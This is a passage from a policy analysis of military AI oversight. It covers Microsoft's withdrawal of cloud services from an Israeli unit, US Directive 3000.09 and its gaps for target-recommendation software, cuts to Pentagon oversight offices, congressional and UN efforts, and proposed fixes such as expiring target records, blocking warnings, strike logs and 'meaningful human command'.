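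That is close to Wei and Shu's remedy, in which the state would own the software that sends tasks to models, applies its rules, records the results and requires human approval. Commercial models would supply analysis in a common format, so that staff could replace one model with another. Their test for buyers is whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification. The department replaced Claude during a war, but it took more than six months.

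Making models replaceable would not remove every kind of dependence. Wei and Shu warn that staff may gradually adjust their expectations to what one supplier's model does well, and these habits could outlast the contract. Two models may also make similar mistakes, and each would need separate testing. Wei and Shu are promoting their own design, which they do not fully disclose. Their paper is conceptual, so it offers no evidence that the design works under the pressure of a campaign.

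Decision sovereignty concerns who holds authority, not how well they use it. No supplier appears to have restricted how Israeli officers used Lavender, yet errors were still reported. Even a state with complete control over its AI needs courts, inspectors or legislators to check how it uses that control.

### Microsoft's withdrawal from an Israeli unit

Microsoft had more power to stop a military customer than Anthropic did, because it ran the computers its customer used. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Some of the data was in the Netherlands. Intelligence sources told the reporters that officers had used the recordings to help choose bombing targets in Gaza.

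In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the August report it opened another review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

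Smith said the reviewers did not look at the customer's data, because of the company's privacy commitments. They examined Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. From these they could tell that the ministry was using AI services and storage in the Netherlands, but not what was in the recordings or what officers did with them. Smith credited the Guardian's reporting, which drew on sources with information Microsoft could not obtain. Employees and outside campaigners had also been pressing the company to end its work for the Israeli military.

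The withdrawal ended some of Microsoft's involvement, but the company's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, and there is no public evidence that the surveillance stopped. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 moved the recordings out of the Dutch data centre within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Microsoft did not act until weeks after the article, which gave the unit time to move them. Stored recordings are also much easier to move than a language model that staff have connected to many systems, so Microsoft's threat of withdrawal had less force than the table of controls might suggest.

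## US rules and oversight bodies for military AI

A supplier's conditions bind the military only while it keeps buying from that supplier. The US Defense Department sets its own limits on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in 2012. The department revised it in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive is policy rather than law, so the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told the congressional armed services committees that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from selecting and killing people without real human control.

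### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive's main requirement is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate". American diplomats said at United Nations talks in 2018 that the word was deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. They added that judgement need not mean manual control. A commander who decides where and when to switch on an automatic gun could therefore meet this requirement without choosing any of its targets.

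The directive does not require that a human always be in the loop, and it allows weapons that attack without a further human decision if senior officials approve them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports the department's position that a human is always in the loop, and that the operator and the chain of command are responsible. That may be true of current practice. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says the department is not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

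Its design rules are more exact. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for instructions. Its controls must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. The tactical director whose order reportedly set off a Patriot launch in 2003 needed that kind of display. The department must test each weapon against realistic enemy countermeasures and retest it after software changes.

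Autonomous weapons also need a senior review at two stages. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check the design, the testing plans and a preliminary legal review. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research under secretary. At this stage the officials must verify that:

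- training and tests have shown that operators can exercise judgement;
- the department can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves;
- someone is monitoring for changes in its data and surroundings.

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review.

Many weapons are exempt from senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised weapons that strike objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks. Patriot's automatic mode would probably be exempt, even though Patriots killed three friendly aircrew in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through testing and legal review.

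The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. The waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain.

Outsiders cannot tell whether a senior review has ever stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) quotes a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through one. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Defense Department spokesperson declined to discuss particular weapons. Its *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still calls the department "largely unforthcoming". Perhaps few weapons needed a review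 because most fit an exemption, but the published record does not show whether they did.

In *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, issued on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year to keep up with AI. The order left the 2023 rules in force until the department replaced them. Annual reviews could keep the definitions current, but a weapon may take years to develop, so officials might judge it by one standard before development and a looser one before it enters service.

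In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the short deadline. Gallego (2026) points to the memorandum's aim of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and warns that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He adds that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident and get an ally to close its bases to American forces. Military planners who care mainly about fighting power therefore also have a reason to want careful testing.

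### A recommendation tool under the directive

Suppose the Army buys a program that combines drone video with phone records to score every building in a district, then lists the highest-scoring buildings first. An officer clicks "approve" next to each one that artillery should attack. Whether the directive covers this program depends first on whether it is part of a weapon system, which the department's dictionary defines as weapons together with the equipment, people and services they need to operate. The program fires nothing and the artillery can work without it, so the department could reasonably treat it as separate. In that case the directive would not apply, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems".

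If the Army built the same program into an armed drone, the directive would apply, but the drone would be semi-autonomous as long as the officer selected each building. The definition explicitly allows software to identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and rank those the operator has selected. The table shows how changes to the tool alter the result.

| Version of the tool | Likely category | Senior review |
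|---|---|---|
| Produces a ranked list, and staff plan any attack separately | Not a weapon system | No, because the directive does not apply |
| Runs in an armed drone, and an officer approves each building | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, but testing and design rules apply |
| Runs in the drone, and an officer approves every truck of one model in a valley | Autonomous weapon, because a model of truck is a class of target | Yes |
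| Runs in the drone, which attacks unless an officer objects within 20 seconds | Autonomous weapon with a supervisor | Yes |

A drone's category does not depend on how well the officer understands a target. Both drones in the second row are semi-autonomous because an officer selects the targets, whether that officer spends an hour or 20 seconds on each building. The test of appropriate human judgement still applies to them, and a strict official could find that 20 seconds fails it. The directive does not require anyone to apply that test to the program in the first row.

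The directive's idea of error also suits weapons better than target lists. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. A missile that strays into a school is plainly an unintended engagement. At Minab, the school was on a target list and the missile apparently hit it as planned. The definition may still cover that strike, since nobody is known to have intended to kill children. But a weapon can do what its commander intended and still cause a disaster because the commander's information was false.

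The laws of war, targeting doctrine and the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI still apply to recommendation tools. The principles call for AI that is "traceable" and "governable", for example. But none of these rules requires three senior officials to approve a recommendation tool before staff use it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close the gap by treating the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system. That would probably cover a system such as Maven, but it would also subject maps, databases and messaging systems to a review designed for weapons, and each important update might need new approval. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets.

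Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* identifies a gap for weapons as well. Some can operate fully autonomously, but the department fields them as semi-autonomous because its doctrine is to use them that way. The directive allows this because it classifies weapons by intended use. Commanders must get approval before using such a weapon beyond its intended use, but in an emergency a crew might be able to do so just by changing a setting.

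### The offices that check practice

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has the best technical evidence. Congress created the office in 1983 so that someone other than a weapon's developers would judge whether the weapon worked in realistic conditions. The director approves test plans for the largest programmes, sees the results and reports to Congress every year. The directive also lets the office set standards for collecting data and retesting weapons after they enter service. The director cannot forbid the department to field a weapon, but the law generally bars a major programme from full production until the director has reported on it.

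In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, about half its previous staff of 94. He said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Some work may have been duplicated, because the services test their own weapons. But the services also want those weapons to pass, and software that developers revise every 90 days, as Maven's once did, needs retesting far more often than a missile.

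Other testing duties belong to officials who also promote AI. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees developmental testing, approves the development of autonomous weapons and, since August 2025, has also supervised the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs Maven. Williams (2026) reports in *Under new management* that Hegseth has also ordered a single manager for unmanned systems. This makes it clearer who is accountable for a faulty drone, but a manager whose job is to deliver drones is not independent when assessing them.

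Civilian-harm staff study the people and buildings around a target and investigate reports of casualties. Lloyd Austin, Hegseth's predecessor, expanded this work in 2022, after the Kabul strike. Congress wrote the department's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law that year. These specialists advise commanders and cannot stop a strike, but they are among the few people whose job is to look for information missing from a target file.

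In March 2025 the press reported that the department planned to close the center and a related policy office. Human Rights Watch found that the department had cut much of their staff by the time of the Minab strike. Hegseth has argued more generally that restrictive rules make soldiers hesitate, and in September 2025 he promised "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Gallego asked him whether the group developing autonomous weapons had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm. In June 2026 the department issued *DTM 26-001* (2026) under its secondary name, the Department of War. It sets rules for public statements about casualties, but these are of little use without staff to assess the casualties.

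Military lawyers advise commanders on individual strikes and review the legality of new weapons. A commander can overrule them, but federal law forbids defence officials from interfering with the independent advice of each service's top lawyer. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he wanted sound constitutional advice from lawyers who did not act as "roadblocks". That September the department authorised up to 600 military lawyers to serve temporarily as immigration judges, which could leave fewer for other work.

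It is hard to measure whether these changes weakened legal advice on targets. A lawyer who has seen superiors dismissed may hesitate to object, but refusals and near-refusals rarely become public. At Minab, even an independent lawyer could have approved the file, because it described the school as a military building. Lawyers would be a better safeguard if every file showed the date of its latest image and they had to ask about old images.

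Inspectors general audit and investigate from inside the department. The Defense Department's inspector general can demand the department's documents and publish findings. It examined Maven's contracts in 2022. However, the secretary can stop an inquiry into operational plans or intelligence on national security grounds, and must then tell Congress why. An inquiry into target selection could easily fall into those categories.

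President Trump dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen of his counterparts at other agencies in January 2025, citing "changing priorities". A federal judge later found that the dismissals broke the law, which required notice to Congress, but did not reinstate the inspectors general. In September 2025 Hegseth ordered changes to complaint procedures so that investigators would close weak cases faster, arguing that complainants had "weaponized" the system against commanders. The aim was legitimate, because long investigations can damage an innocent officer's career. But a valid warning about a target database might look weak at first if the evidence is classified or scattered across several offices.

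### Congress and the September 2026 hearing

Congress can forbid a weapon, refuse to pay for it or compel officials to testify, but it depends on the department for most of its information. In October 2025 the department told its staff to coordinate all contact with Congress through its legislative affairs office, arguing that unauthorised contacts could undermine its priorities. Using a single office can prevent contradictory answers, but it makes it harder for legislators to hear informally from a worried tester or analyst.

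Recent defence laws have required more reporting without setting a standard for human control. The law for fiscal year 2025 required regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws, describes an addition to that requirement, which concerns legal reviews. The section's title refers to notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, so legislators should learn when the department waives a senior review. This rule would not alert them to a recommendation tool outside the directive, because such a tool needs no waiver.

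In 2026 a Senate panel also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The rules become law only if both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto.

On 16 September 2026, members of Congress heard evidence on military AI, including software that recommends targets. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists James McGovern, a Democrat, and Chris Smith, a Republican, as hosts. It lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, and none from the Defense Department or a supplier. Oliverio reported from a congressional hearing that day that AI might produce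 targets faster than people could authenticate them.

These witnesses could explain the risks and the law but could not show how long American officers had spent on each target in Iran. The commission cannot write legislation, and the armed services committees have far more influence over the department. Six weeks later, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out in *Questions for Congress* what legislators should ask defence officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians. Congress would learn more from a few records made at the time of a strike than from another general assurance that humans make the decisions.

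### International talks

Since 2017 governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a group of experts under a United Nations treaty on conventional weapons. The group works by consensus, so any one country can block a result. Its latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement by the end of 2026 and report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding.

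Countries have disagreed about the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) note in *Meaningful Human Command* that the group has moved from that phrase to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Countries that prefer "judgment", such as the United States, can accept the newer wording, but it could also let each government decide what its context requires.

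Separate, informal UN talks in June 2026 covered military AI more broadly but could not bind anyone. Human Rights Watch's briefing for the talks, *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), describes AI that helps decide whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh expected harm to civilians. Such talks could cover systems like Lavender and Maven, which an agreement limited to autonomous weapons would probably leave out.

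US President Trump and Chinese President Xi discussed the human role in military AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", and Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details.

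Two years earlier, both governments had published a narrower commitment that humans would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Because that commitment is public, others can cite it against them. The Shenzhen understanding is broader but much harder to apply, because the meaning of "involved" is unclear. If it means that an officer must approve each target, the understanding would rule out some weapons that Directive 3000.09 allows. If it means only that a person must take some part in the process, every strike described in the cases above would comply. Still, a private understanding could lead to a written one, and in September the two governments had announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

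### Repairs to target records and warnings

The military's main objection to additional checks is that they take time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), which urges policymakers to address the risks of autonomous targeting, accepts that there is a serious case for military AI. It says AI can shorten decisions by processing information faster than any human team. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also cites pressure from competitors that may develop autonomous weapons themselves. If an enemy launcher is about to fire, even a short delay can lead to deaths. How far this objection applies depends on the check and the target.

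In the database layer, an expiry date would make a target record unusable until someone had checked it. The benefit depends on how often buildings change. If a database has *N* records, a fraction *c* of them become wrong each year, and staff check each record every *T* years, then the average number of wrong records is about:

*N* × *c* × *T* / 2

The 2 is there because a record that becomes wrong between two checks stays wrong for half the interval on average. The table assumes 20,000 records, of which 0.5 percent become wrong each year, and 20 minutes per check. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that every check finds the error.

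| Time between checks | Wrong records on an average day | Checking time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 500 | 667 hours |
| 1 year | 50 | 6,667 hours |
| 3 months | 12 or 13 | 26,667 hours |

An analyst who works 1,700 hours a year could do about a quarter of the annual checks, so four analysts could remove nine-tenths of the errors left by a ten-year cycle. But 50 wrong records would remain, so staff would also need to look at a new image shortly before a strike.

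The reported history of Minab is the best evidence for expiry dates, because analysts apparently reviewed the site several times and left the old label in place. An expiry rule would need to require a new image, since a reviewer could otherwise renew the record without checking the site. Speed is a weak objection for fixed buildings, which analysts can check in peacetime. Mobile launchers need different treatment, because their positions may be out of date within minutes.

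In the software layer, a warning could block approval until someone resolved it. At Minab, officers reportedly received warnings about old intelligence and went ahead anyway, which supports adding a block. However, *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026), a review of research from several fields, warns of alert fatigue, in which staff who see too many warnings start to ignore important ones. If each block has an override button, officers may learn to press it automatically.

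A medical experiment shows that blocking can both help and harm. In 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues reported on a hospital computer alert that appeared when doctors ordered two drugs that interact dangerously. Its designers made it hard, but not impossible, to override. Doctors who received the alert dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the control group. The researchers ended the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

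A targeting block could save civilians, but it could also delay an urgent attack. It would therefore work best if limited to a few serious discrepancies in the data, such as a public map showing a school at a fixed target. A named senior officer could be allowed to override the block after recording a reason. An air-defence crew with ten seconds to act could not resolve such a discrepancy, so its software needs fixing before the crew goes on duty.

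### Repairs to oversight, deployment and command

After a strike, logs would help the department and Congress check what happened. A useful log would show which data the software used, what it recommended, which warnings appeared and how long each person had the file open. The directive already requires technology in autonomous weapons to be auditable by "relevant personnel", but those people may all work for the department. An outside reviewer with a security clearance, such as an auditor working for Congress, would need a legal right to see the records.

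Earlier inquiries show how much such records matter. Investigators used recorded data to check the testimony of the Vincennes crew. The Patriot battalion's recorders had reportedly failed, which left the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown in dispute. Researchers lack comparable records for Somalia and Minab.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to logging than speed, because logging takes little of an operator's time but a log can reveal sources or show an enemy how to fool the software. Reviewers with security clearances reduce that risk and could publish totals, such as how often officers overrode a warning. But logs don't ensure that anyone will publish what they show. The Minab report, for example, has not been released.

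Hazard analysis before deployment would change the work of suppliers and the department. In Leveson's method, analysts first list the losses to prevent, such as the destruction of a school. They then draw the control loops between people, software and offices, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what might cause each one. For Maven, they could ask what would happen if staff expected the software to flag old intelligence and it did not. The method is meant to prompt such questions, even ones that may seem obvious only after Minab, by making analysts examine every piece of feedback a controller relies on.

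Leveson describes an early use of the method on the American missile defence system. Two analysts found so many unexpected ways the system might launch an interceptor by mistake that officials delayed testing and deployment by about six months. This is direct evidence that the method can find hazards in a large military system, although it comes from the method's inventor. The military objects to such delays, and six months is a long time for a language model that a newer one may soon replace. Teams could repeat only the parts of the analysis that a new version affects, as long as the surrounding procedures stayed the same.

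Hepworth and colleagues propose a change to the command layer. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines have little autonomy and people must supervise them closely. They prefer "meaningful human command", which draws on the long military tradition of mission command. A commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Human control would then depend more on how a whole unit of people and machines worked under its commander than on who approved the last step.

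This fits how armed forces already operate and answers the objection about speed better than the other proposals. A commander responsible for fifty drones cannot steer each one, but can decide where they may fly and what they may attack. Hepworth and colleagues cite Australian doctrine, under which a commander has responsibility, authority and accountability. That could keep blame from falling entirely on a junior operator who had 20 seconds to review a target.

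Their criticism applies best to people who want an operator to choose every target shortly before an attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven already allowed for control at a distance. Meaningful human command would still have to meet their tracking and tracing conditions, because otherwise a commander could be accountable for software that nobody in the unit understood.

Mission command also relies on mutual trust, shared understanding and subordinates who notice when an order no longer makes sense. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines can meet several of these principles only in some circumstances. People can also fail to meet them. In 1994 the F-15 and Black Hawk pilots trusted the rest of their operation but did not share an accurate picture of the airspace. In Gaza, the Israeli officers who spoke to reporters said that commanders made it very clear they wanted more targets, and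 that subordinates shortened their checks in response.

The evidence for meaningful human command is so far conceptual. Hepworth and colleagues use an invented operation to illustrate how it might work, which cannot establish whether it would prevent mistakes. Researchers could test this in an exercise by giving several units the same software and secretly placing outdated records among their targets. They could then compare how many of those records each unit caught under different command arrangements, and how long the checks took.
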